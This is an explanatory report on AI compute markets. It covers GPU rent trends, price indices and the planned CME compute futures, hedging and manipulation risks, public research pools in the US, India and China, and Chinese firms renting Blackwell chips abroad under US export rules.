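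Pluralis hopes to pay contributors from sales instead. If the complete model can't leave the network, users have to go through the network to use it, and contributors could share the fees. The model would have to compete with free open models and with suppliers on inference marketplaces, who can cut their prices from one request to the next. Until the model earns money, an owner like the film studio gives up about $1.25 an hour in rent for each A100 it contributes.

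## GPU price indices and futures

Future GPU rental prices matter both to developers that reserve GPUs for years and to neoclouds that borrow to buy them. Several companies now publish price indices, which are averages of current rents. Exchanges want to base futures on these indices. Futures are contracts in which a buyer and a seller fix a price in advance.

### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

AWS's list price for a machine with eight H100s covers almost the whole period on the same terms. AWS launched the machine in July 2023 at $98.32 an hour, or $12.29 per GPU. In June 2025, it cut the price by 44% to $55.04, or $6.88 per GPU. The price was still $55.04 in June 2026, according to *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training models with cheap cloud capacity, and in September, according to *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI tools for scientists.

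List prices miss much of the rise and fall in H100 rents. During the 2023 shortage, H100s rented for as much as $8 an hour at smaller clouds. The price of buying one rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). At $8 an hour, even a $40,000 GPU earned back its price in about seven months, before running costs. Many companies bought GPUs to rent out, and by late 2024 some were offering H100s for about $2 an hour. At that rate, the same chip would take more than two years to earn back its price. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a preprint, attributes much of the fall in H100 rents to oversupply rather than to better chips.

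Rents rose again in 2026. In May, Semafor reported that the cost of renting a Blackwell chip had doubled since February. Even the H100, by then a four-year-old design, rented for $2.74 an hour in October, based on completed transactions. That was more than the cheapest offers two years earlier.

The first signs of softening came in late November, when SpaceX cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters. The early-December reports then described cheaper multi-year contracts but fairly steady current rents. Traded futures would show both, because the price for the next month would hold while the prices for later years fell.

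### Why measures disagree

In October 2026, a measure of prices in completed H100 rentals was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while a measure of advertised rates was $3.53. For a developer that needs 1,000 H100s for three months, the difference is about $1.7 million. An advertised rate is what a customer pays without negotiating, and large customers usually negotiate. A provider can also advertise a rate that nobody pays.

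An index's level also depends on which providers it covers and how it weights them. *AquiLLM* found on-demand H100s at about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and $7 to $11 from hyperscalers. If every specialist cloud charged $2.50 and every hyperscaler charged $9, an index would stand at $3.15 with a 10% weight on hyperscalers and at $4.45 with a 30% weight.

Contract terms matter just as much. In June, *Spotlight* found that AWS, Google and Microsoft charged an average of $10.08 an hour for an H100 on demand and $2.87 for spot capacity. Such differences probably also explain why SemiAnalysis put the market rate for an H200 at $6.53 in November, more than twice the October figure for H100 transactions. The two chips have the same peak speed, and the H200's larger memory is unlikely to justify the price difference. SemiAnalysis may have been looking at large networked clusters, which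 cost more per chip than single machines.

Index providers handle these differences in their own ways:

| Index provider | What goes into the index | Exchange planning futures on it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Prices from cloud companies, hyperscalers, data centres and private rentals | CME Group |
| Ornn | Completed transactions only | Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) |
| Compute Desk | Private transactions reported by cloud companies, plus offers | Architect, Nodal Exchange |

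Silicon Data turns its prices into a standard hourly rate for each type of chip, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Compute Desk adjusts each price for the machine's configuration and location before averaging, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Markets Media (2026) reports that Ornn describes its index as the first to use only completed transactions. This method excludes rates that nobody pays, but it may provide little data on days with few transactions.

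Adjusting for quality is difficult even when chips have the same name. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented NVIDIA GPUs can vary by as much as 38%. If two H100s each rent for $3 an hour and one does 38% less work, the slower one costs $4.84 for the work the faster one does in an hour.

A common unit of work would help only partly. Li and colleagues describe the "degree of compute", which the Chinese company DataCanvas already uses for billing. One degree equals 312 trillion operations per second for one hour, so an hour on an H100 is about 3.2 degrees at peak speed. But chips fall short of their peak speeds by different amounts, so a degree from one machine may do less work than a degree from another.

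Compute Desk's index excludes the largest rentals because it relies on independent neoclouds. Google's lease from SpaceX, for example, covers about 80 million GPU-hours a month at a privately negotiated rate of around $11.50 per GPU-hour. An index can therefore average small rentals accurately but be a poor guide to what the biggest developers pay.

### The futures that CME Group planned

CME Group, which runs several of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced in August 2026 that it would list two futures contracts on 5 October. One would follow Silicon Data's daily index of H100 rents, and the other would follow its index for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Each contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for an average month, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Traders would quote prices in dollars per GPU-hour, so a one-cent change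 would be worth $7.30 per contract. CME planned a separate contract for each of the next 36 months.

The contracts settle in cash. When a contract expires, its buyer receives

(index at settlement − agreed price) × 730 × number of contracts

and the seller pays that amount. If the result is negative, the buyer pays the seller instead. Neither side needs to own a GPU or want to use one.

Before that, the exchange requires both sides to deposit collateral, called margin, and to cover any losses as the price moves. This protects each trader if the other cannot pay.

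CME had several competitors. ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced its plan with Ornn in May, and Architect, a company led by a former president of FTX US, announced a compute exchange the same month. Li and colleagues report that Nodal Exchange followed in September with plans for cash-settled contracts covering NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and the previous generation. OneChronos was also preparing a market. Competing contracts give traders a choice of index but could also split a small number of traders among several markets.

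### The delay in Washington

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, did not finish reviewing CME's two contracts in time for their launch. It opened a consultation on compute derivatives in August and accepted comments until 20 October. It extended its review of the contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

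CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The consultation drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The extended review period has passed, but as of 5 December there appears to have been no public decision, and CME's contracts do not appear to be trading.

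Commentators disagree about whether compute is a commodity. The law firm Cahill argues that a GPU-hour easily meets the definition in US law, which would bring it under the CFTC. In Axios's *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026), Kelly Littlepage, the chief executive of OneChronos, says that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity" because it is not interchangeable, storable or transportable. Both can be right, since the legal definition also covers services and rights. Littlepage's objection matters more for the index, because US law lets exchanges list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and a false price is harder to detect when every rental is different.

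### Hedging the rent of 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a developer will need 1,000 H100s for three months, or 2.19 million GPU-hours. At the October rate of $2.74 an hour, the rent would be $6.0 million. The developer worries that rents will rise before it signs a lease. If futures for those months also trade at $2.74, it can buy 1,000 contracts for each month, or 3,000 in total.

If rents and the index then rise to $3.50, the developer pays $7.67 million in rent, about $1.66 million more than planned. It gains the same amount on its futures. At CME's published fees for non-members, buying 3,000 contracts and holding them to settlement would cost about $20,550, or just under one cent per GPU-hour.

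If rents fall to $2, the developer saves $1.62 million on rent and loses $1.62 million on the futures. It has fixed its cost at $2.74 and given up the benefit of cheaper compute. However, it may have to pay for losses on the futures weeks before it gets the savings on rent.

The match is exact only if the developer's own rent follows the index. Its final cost per GPU-hour is

own rent − (index at settlement − agreed price)

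so any gap between its rent and the index remains. Traders call this **basis risk**. In the table, the developer's rent rises to $3.50 in every case, but the index does not always follow.

| Index at settlement | Extra rent | Gain or loss on futures | Extra cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | $1,664,000 | gain of $1,664,000 | $0 |
| $3.00 | $1,664,000 | gain of $569,000 | $1,095,000 |
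| $2.74 | $1,664,000 | $0 | $1,664,000 |
| $2.50 | $1,664,000 | loss of $526,000 | $2,190,000 |

In the last row, the developer would have been better off without the hedge. This could happen if its own provider ran short of capacity while rents elsewhere fell. AWS's list price was the same in June and September 2026, so futures would have exposed a customer paying that price to a risk it did not otherwise have.

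A developer that knows how closely its rent has followed the index can choose a better number of contracts. The share of its GPU-hours to hedge that leaves the least uncertainty is

*ρ* × (variability of own rent / variability of index)

where *ρ* is the correlation between changes in the two prices and variability is their standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.8 and both prices vary equally, the developer should buy 2,400 contracts instead of 3,000. The remaining uncertainty is √(1 − *ρ*²) of the original, or 60%. Even a fairly high correlation thus leaves more than half of the usual swing in the developer's costs. Nobody yet has a long record of such correlations for GPUs, and one from 2024 might be of little use after the shortage of 2026.

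The hedge also depends on the developer still wanting H100s. NVIDIA releases a new generation every 18 to 24 months, and *AI Token Futures Market* warns that the chips behind a 12-month physical-delivery contract could be obsolete by delivery. Cash settlement does not remove the problem, because a developer that buys H100 futures for 2029 may by then want a newer chip whose rent has moved differently.

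### Why storage formulas fail

Traders can usually work out what a future on gold should cost. If gold costs *S* today, the interest rate is *r* and storage costs a fraction *c* of its value each year, the price for delivery in *T* years should be close to

*F* = *S* × e^((*r* + *c*)*T*)

If a gold future costs more than today's gold price plus interest and storage, a trader can borrow money, buy gold now, store it and deliver it later at a guaranteed profit. Traders who do this narrow the gap. For an H100-hour at $2.74, with 5% interest and free storage, the same calculation gives a one-year futures price of $2.88.

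Nobody can carry out that trade with compute, because a GPU-hour from October 2026 cannot be stored for sale in October 2027. Buying the GPU does not solve the problem, because although the owner will have new hours to sell in a year, their value will depend on demand and on the chips that competitors have by then.

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* adapts the formula by adding the rate at which newer chips erode the value of an old one:

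*F* = *S* × e^((*r* + *u* − *q* − *η*)*T*)

Here *u* is the cost of reselling a claim on compute, *q* is the benefit of having capacity reserved, and *η* is the rate of obsolescence. The preprint sets *η* at 25% a year for the first two and a half years after a successor chip launches. For contracts that are easy to resell, it assumes the other terms roughly cancel. This gives a price of $2.13 for a year from now, 75 cents below the storage formula's price.

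This price is an estimate, and no trade forces market prices to match it. According to the preprint, the formula gives only a rough indication if a customer cannot transfer its contract, since *u* is then infinite, and even transferable contracts have no unique correct price. This is because traders cannot buy anything to offset a provider's sudden failure or the early arrival of a much better chip. CME's cash-settled futures avoid the risk of provider failure, since no provider has to deliver anything. The formula also starts from today's rent, which may be unusually high or low because of a passing shortage or glut, and an obsolescence rate alone could not have predicted the rise of 2026.

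Futures prices for compute would therefore depend mainly on what traders expect rents to be and on who is keener to hedge. Suppose most traders expect H100s to rent for $2.50 an hour a year from now. If neoclouds and their lenders want protection against falling rents more than developers want it against rising ones, futures for that date might trade at $2.30. The 20-cent difference would attract speculators to buy them. Developers who bought them would lock in less than the expected rent, and neoclouds would in effect be paying the difference as an insurance premium.

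A hedge can still work if its owner can hold it until the contract expires. *On the spot-futures no-arbitrage relations in commodity markets* (2015) shows in a theoretical model that futures prices converge to the spot price whether or not the good can be stored. A cash-settled contract bases its final payment on the index. Before expiry, however, traders can't store GPU time to profit from a gap between the futures price and today's rent, so the futures price may swing widely as opinions change.

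Silicon Data already publishes its own forward prices up to 36 months ahead, but nobody is obliged to trade at them. A futures price would be more credible because traders would have committed money at that price, provided that enough people traded contracts for distant months.

### Cash, but no GPUs

If GPUs run out, the developer in the example gets $1.66 million but no computing capacity. The money covers the higher price only if a provider has 1,000 H100s available and will rent them to this developer. A reservation both fixes the price and gives the developer a claim on actual machines, and a future can replace only the fixed price. A future also gives its buyer no say over who owns the chips, who can take them back or who can see what they are used for.

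Futures could still affect access indirectly. Some developers reserve capacity early mainly because they fear higher prices. If they could hedge instead, they might rent for shorter periods and leave more chips for others. Developers that fear finding no chips at all, probably including the biggest labs, would keep their reservations.

Futures might also make it easier for a smaller neocloud to borrow. The neocloud in the earlier example had 20,000 GPUs and lost $175 million a year when rents fell from $3 to $2. If it had sold futures on all of that capacity at $3 and the index had fallen to $2, its gains on the futures would have offset that loss, and a lender could count on steadier income. But futures pay only for a fall in price. If 40% of the GPUs then stood idle, the neocloud would lose another $140 million a year. Futures would not cover that loss, though NVIDIA's promise to buy unsold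 capacity would. CME's contracts also extend only three years ahead, while many loans and leases last five.

Rising rents could be even more dangerous for this neocloud. To hedge all its GPUs for three years, it would have to sell 720,000 contracts. If futures for every month rose by $1, it would owe about $526 million in margin almost at once. Its tenants would pay the extra rent only gradually over the three years, unless it had already promised them a fixed price. A company with $150 million of its own money would need a bank's help to make that margin payment. Transformer describes how such demands can turn into a "margin spiral", in which traders sell other assets to raise cash and push prices further against themselves.

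The market also needs speculators to take the other side of these hedges. Frank Partnoy, a law professor at Berkeley and former derivatives designer, told Transformer that "there have to be enough people willing to bet against you". Hedgeweek relays a warning that derivatives could bring more speculative money into a market where capacity is already tight. Buying cash-settled futures does not take GPUs off the market, and a provider that holds back GPU-hours in the hope of a higher price loses those hours for good. Speculation could still raise rents if providers used the futures price as a guide when pricing new contracts.

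Manipulating a GPU price index becomes profitable when the futures market is much larger than the rentals behind the index. Suppose an index averages the prices of 10 million GPU-hours a month. A trader who rents a tenth of them at 50 cents above the market rate spends an extra $500,000 and raises the index by five cents. If the trader holds futures on 20 million GPU-hours (about 27,400 contracts), the futures gain $1 million. With a simple average, the scheme is profitable whenever the futures position covers more GPU-hours than the index does, whatever the overpayment. An index provider can make this harder by discarding unusual prices, and an exchange can limit the size of each trader's position. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which wants the CFTC to permit compute futures, also recommends position limits and market surveillance.

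False GPU prices can look normal. David Wender, a former trader now at the start-up Symmetric Research, told Transformer that a cloud company could quote an inflated GPU price and quietly offset it with cheaper storage or other services in the same deal. The customer's total bill would stay the same or fall, but the reported price would support the value of the company's chips and the loans secured by them.

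GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, notes that Silicon Data and Ornn both operate GPU marketplaces, and that the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data. These overlapping interests are a reason for regulators to examine how each index is calculated and who can influence it, though they are not evidence of wrongdoing.

Architect's founder, Brett Harrison, cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a precedent. Electricity, like computing capacity, is hard to store, and Enron's traders used their influence over physical supply to create shortages and profit from the higher prices. Transformer considers a repeat unlikely because compute futures would trade on regulated exchanges with collateral, whereas Enron traded privately. Those rules make it more likely that traders can pay their debts, but they do much less to stop a company with hundreds of thousands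 of GPUs from influencing rents by deciding how many to offer. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology companies whose prices and infrastructure the futures depend on.

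## Public pools for researchers: the United States, India and China

Reservations, resale markets and GPU futures, which pay out in cash, serve only buyers who have money. A university group with a computing budget of $20,000 gets little from any of them. The governments of the United States, India and China have each tried to direct capacity to users the market doesn't serve. The US government gives researchers free time on public supercomputers and on chips that companies donate. India pays part of the rent at private data centres. China built more data centres than it had customers for and plans a national network to sell their spare capacity.

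### The American pool

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and counts 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits as partners.

Much of the computing comes from supercomputers that scientists in other fields also use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the first machines in the pool were together about as fast as 5,000 H100s. But one supercomputer, Summit, accounted for 87.5% of that speed, and it was due to retire in October 2024.

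The pool now has newer chips but less total capacity. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five public systems with 1,360 H100-class GPUs, along with about 900 A100s and some older chips. Together, these GPUs have the peak speed of roughly 1,800 H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost six years, even if one project had the 1,360 newest GPUs to itself.

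Companies also donate to the pool. Voltage Park, a GPU cloud company, promised one million H100-hours, according to NSF. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, those hours are worth about $2.7 million. The 110,000 GPUs that Google leases from SpaceX provide that many GPU-hours in just over nine hours. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing.

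Credits buy less computing than their dollar value suggests if researchers have to spend them at list prices. Microsoft's $20 million would pay for about two million GPU-hours at the June 2026 average of $10.08 an hour for an on-demand H100, compared with about seven million at the spot average of $2.87. In either case, the donation costs Microsoft less than $20 million if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

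### Applying for time

A researcher applies with a proposal of up to three pages, which must include a calculation of the GPU-hours needed. The applicant must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, use the time within 12 months and make the results openly available. At least two reviewers judge whether the method is feasible, whether the team needs the resources and whether it is ready to use them. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines and may change the amount of computing time.

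The wait for NAIRR resources seems to have grown. In 2024, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page said requests submitted by the 15th would be decided by the end of the month. By September 2025, the NAIRR Pilot (2025) told applicants to expect a decision within three months, then one to three weeks for setup. By comparison, a start-up can rent a small cluster with a credit card the same day.

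Dahan and colleagues warn applicants that proposals often fail because the team has not shown experience at the scale it asks for. Requiring this experience is sensible when machines are scarce, but it favours groups that have already had access to large ones. NAIRR added start-up projects as a way round this requirement. They give a team up to three months on one machine to run tests, and reviewers decide on them within two weeks.

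Demand exceeded supply from the first round. In May 2024, NSF's director said that reviewers had endorsed about 50 projects, but the pilot had resources for only 35 (FedScoop, *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*). By April 2025, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). Some of the other 250 or more requests were probably still under review. By September 2026, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators.

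NAIRR publishes project leaders' names and information about what each received, so outsiders can learn more about who uses this pool than about who uses the chips in any of the commercial leases.

### What donors can decide

NSF sets the focus areas, which include AI for science as well as interpretability, security and trust. Donors then influence who gets their resources. Every provider has a representative on the matching committee, and some companies limited their donations to particular topics. Anthropic offered access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society.

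This can be awkward for a researcher who expects to find faults in a donor's product. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but only if they request only government-funded resources. A researcher who wants OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models has to accept that the company may see the proposal first.

Antypas, who directs NSF's office for research computing, describes the companies' contributions as voluntary. By January 2026, NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, AWS and Google Cloud were "on pause", which left new applicants with three of the six cloud providers. Dahan and colleagues give no reason. The companies may have stopped giving, or researchers may have used up the pledged resources. AWS had promised credits for at least 20 projects, fairly few for a programme with hundreds.

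Publicly owned capacity can disappear too. When Summit retired, the pool probably lost more computing power than all three paused clouds had provided.

### What researchers could not have bought

CSET calculated that NAIRR had allocated 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP by mid-2024, assuming that the machines ran at peak speed. If the 35 first-round projects shared this equally and achieved 40% of peak speed, each received the equivalent of roughly 25,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $70,000 at the October 2026 price. The typical project probably received much less, because Summit was open only to projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine, and these large grants would raise the average.

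A well-funded laboratory can find $70,000, but at many university groups that money would otherwise pay a researcher. Universities could more easily pay for the computing that smaller grants provide. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a course in which 150 students use 3,000 GPU-hours for their final projects. At a marketplace price of $1.25 an hour for an A100, this would cost less than $4,000. The course benefits more from the ready-made software and training that come with the grant than from the computing time.

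For some safety research, the grant determines whether the work can be done. Antypas highlights a University of Washington project on removing backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and a University of Utah project on the robustness of compressed language models. The NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page credits the pilot with making possible Hubble, an open-source tool for studying why language models memorise parts of their training data. Researchers who study how training produces such behaviour have to train models, often many times with small changes, so credits for a company's API cannot replace GPUs.

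The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) also lists AI safety among the round's aims. But the pool is far too small for anyone to repeat a frontier training run and check what happened in it, and donated computing time does not give researchers access to the internals of a lab's closed models.

### Public money and the machines at Argonne

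The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making NAIRR permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) announced on 1 September that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre. SpaceX will charge Anthropic that much about every eight hours at the December rate. The NSF money pays for coordination, a website, training and support. It does not pay for new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals.

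New capacity therefore has to come from other budgets or from donors. In August, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $655 million for AI as a whole, about a third less than the $965 million in its 2025 plan. In the request, NSF promises to take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. Congress may well provide more, since it rejected the administration's proposed cuts to NSF for 2026, according to George Mason University. A Senate bill, S.4441, would establish NAIRR in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to let it lapse.

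In October 2025, the Energy Department announced a partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle to build two much larger supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, was due in 2026, and Solstice will have 100,000. Under the earlier assumptions about Blackwell chips, Solstice could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. Its peak speed would be about 140 times that of NAIRR's public GPUs.

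The share of Solstice that researchers will get is unclear. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", but it does not state what each side pays or what share of the chips each receives. If researchers got half, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy their whole share for 23 days. If they got a tenth, it would do so for almost four months. Priority matters as much as the percentage, because a laboratory with a right to half the GPU-hours, but only when the companies do not need the chips, has something closer to spot capacity.

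The announcement mentions training "new frontier models" for open science, so publicly funded researchers could in principle work at a scale NAIRR cannot offer. The Energy Department lists energy, security and scientific discovery as the machines' purposes. A proposal to study the safety of commercial chatbots would have to fit one of these.

### India's subsidised rents

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of more than ₹10,300 crore (₹103 billion, or about $1.2 billion), lowers the price of GPU use for approved users. It does not buy the GPUs itself; private companies finance and run them. According to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead*, there are 14 such providers.

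The providers' bids averaged ₹115.85 (about $1.34) per GPU-hour across different kinds of chip, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. High-end chips cost about ₹150. Users pay around ₹65 on average. veda.ng, a personal website, cites press reports that the mission pays 40% of the bill and the user 60%. That split would put the user's share of the average bid at about ₹69.50, fairly close to the published ₹65.

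In March 2026, a minister told parliament that the IndiaAI Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs and approved 190 projects. New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that government entities had 78 of the projects, and start-ups and small businesses had 46. The government was thus the largest group of users named, and it could presumably have paid for computing in other ways.

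The number of GPUs is a poor guide to how much computing anyone did. The Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* announced more than 34,000 GPUs on 30 May 2025. About two weeks later, officials reviewing the programme found that providers had installed around 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Providers may have installed the rest since, but an installed GPU can still be idle, and the official totals do not include hours of use.

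If users kept all 38,231 GPUs busy all year, they would use 335 million GPU-hours. At a subsidy of about ₹50 an hour, this would cost the state roughly ₹1,700 crore a year, or a sixth of the mission's entire budget. The mission also has to pay for datasets, training courses and support for start-ups, so it probably never planned for full use.

India pays the subsidy only when somebody rents a chip, so the state does not pay for idle ones. The provider bears the risk that chips sit idle, unlike a provider with a take-or-pay contract. It also has a reason to rent to other customers when market prices rise. A company that agreed to supply an H100 for ₹150 an hour, or about $1.74, could have rented it out for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. Whether users keep their chips then depends on how firmly the contracts hold providers to their bids.

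In February 2026, India's government announced plans for another 20,000 GPUs, which would bring the total to 58,000, according to Elets eGov. The government's Digital India website still listed "more than 38 thousand" in November, though the text may have been out of date.

### Grants compared with a frontier run

India has concentrated its support far more than the United States. It received over 500 proposals under the mission and selected 12 start-ups in the first two phases, according to the Press Information Bureau. Sarvam, which develops models for Indian languages, won the largest allocation, with 4,096 H100s. The subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore of the ₹246.71 crore total cost, or 40%, although an Outlook Business article is titled *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The state may have covered the rest in another way.

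If the total cost was all for GPU time at ₹150 an hour, it paid for about 16 million GPU-hours, enough to run Sarvam's 4,096 chips for five and a half months. At 40% utilisation, those hours would provide 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. CSET's calculations imply that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Grant or donation | H100-hours | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
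| Average project in NAIRR's first round (estimate) | 25,000 | 0.04% |
| EleutherAI's donation to NAIRR for one scientific model | up to 100,000 | up to 0.14% |
| Voltage Park's whole donation to NAIRR | 1 million | 1.4% |
| Sarvam's allocation in India (estimate) | 16 million | 24% |
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 100% |

Some frontier runs are larger than the one in the last row. Sarvam's allocation was about 5% of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4.

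Large allocations to a few companies leave less computing capacity for everyone else. Three other start-ups expected allocations comparable to Sarvam's. If they received them, the four companies had about 16,400 GPUs, or 43% of the pool as it stood in March 2026. The same 16 million GPU-hours would have supported more than 600 projects of the average size in NAIRR's first round. Indian officials chose to back a few attempts at a national model, though some experts quoted by Outlook Business would have preferred more spending on inference and practical uses. Nobody can get enough capacity from the American pool for a training run the size of GPT-4's. Antypas suggests that groups of institutions may need to combine for the largest projects.

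### China's half-empty data centres

China's problem started with overbuilding. In 2022, the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to put data centres in western regions with cheap energy and serve customers in the east. Local governments and investors joined in, often expecting state bodies to buy the capacity. Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment for 2024, ten times as much as the year before. By mid-2025, the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres.

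Four people told Reuters that these centres were only 20% to 30% utilised. If a chip costs 10 yuan an hour to own and run, a centre at 25% utilisation has to charge 40 yuan an hour to break even, and that price will attract even fewer customers. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a figure of under 5% from a Chinese government research centre, but that is for ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it does not show how busy the AI chips were.

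China's government plans to sell the spare capacity through a state-run cloud. The industry ministry is working with China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom to connect the computing sites, and aims for standard connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

Distance is one obstacle. The western project had a target of 20 milliseconds for the delay between a site and its users, and many sites missed it. Some could hardly have met it, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between Shanghai and Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, takes at least 33 milliseconds. That delay rules out high-frequency trading, but a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice it. It doesn't affect training at a single western site either. Distance becomes a serious problem only if one training run has to use several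 sites at once.

Incompatible chips are probably the harder obstacle. Many centres have NVIDIA GPUs, others have Huawei's Ascend chips, and some have both. Developers write software for NVIDIA's chips with a system called CUDA and for Huawei's with one called CANN (Tom's Hardware, *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*). A program written for one doesn't run on the other without changes. Chen Yili, an engineer at a think tank affiliated with the ministry, told a conference that users would only need to state how much computing power they want and "not need to worry about what chips are at the bottom layer".

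This is realistic for inference. The cloud can prepare a version of a popular open model for each kind of chip and send each request to whichever site is free, much as OpenRouter does. For training, it can pick a site with suitable chips and run the whole job there. But if one city has 500 idle Ascend chips and another has 500 idle NVIDIA GPUs, the network can offer two 500-chip jobs but not one 1,000-chip job. The two kinds of chip would need matching software to exchange results before they could share a training run. China can therefore have a large surplus of computing power and still lack big clusters of advanced chips, which some of its companies rent abroad.

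Chinese cities also use compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill at an approved data centre. Like India's subsidy, a voucher helps the user directly, and the state pays only when someone redeems it. Vouchers are also a cheap way for a local government to fill a centre it has already paid for. But if a city accepts its vouchers only at local centres, a start-up may have to choose between discounted chips that its software can't use and paying full price elsewhere.

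The state planner has meanwhile made it harder to build more capacity by banning local governments from small computing projects. It also wants new data centres to meet a minimum level of utilisation and have a signed agreement from a buyer for their computing power. CoreWeave's lenders ask for similar assurances before they finance a cluster.

Chen said that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for organising and scheduling. Local centres would then have more customers but less control over whom they serve. The cloud's operator would see the demand at every connected site and could put a favoured laboratory or a ministry at the front of the queue.

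## Renting chips across borders: Chinese customers and US export controls

US export controls stop NVIDIA from selling its Blackwell chips in China without a licence, but until November 2026 they generally allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in places such as Jakarta or Osaka. These rentals gave Chinese developers access to the large clusters of advanced chips that they lacked at home.

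### Why a rental was not an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which an item gets a new user or purpose within the same foreign country. All three apply to the chip itself, but when an engineer in Shanghai sends a program to a data centre in Jakarta, the chip stays in place with the same owner and only data crosses the border.

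The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, accepted this reasoning in January 2009. It advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies have built their compliance procedures around this view for nearly twenty years.

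The controls therefore applied to whoever bought the chips. An Indonesian telephone company could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a Chinese start-up that was not allowed to buy them itself.

### Three rentals

That is roughly what happened with INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips it uses from NVIDIA to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, and then to the Indonesian company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so INF Tech gained the use of about 2,300 chips in Jakarta. Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell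 GPUs* reports that lawyers still considered the arrangement legal. The deal was lawful because the chips stayed in Indonesia, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China.

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned a rental almost 16 times as large. In March 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted them for research outside China and for customers around the world. Aolani would own and operate the cluster, although it had only about $100 million of hardware at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that it was unclear who was paying for the expansion. NVIDIA had no objection, provided that Aolani followed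 US export rules when building the cluster.

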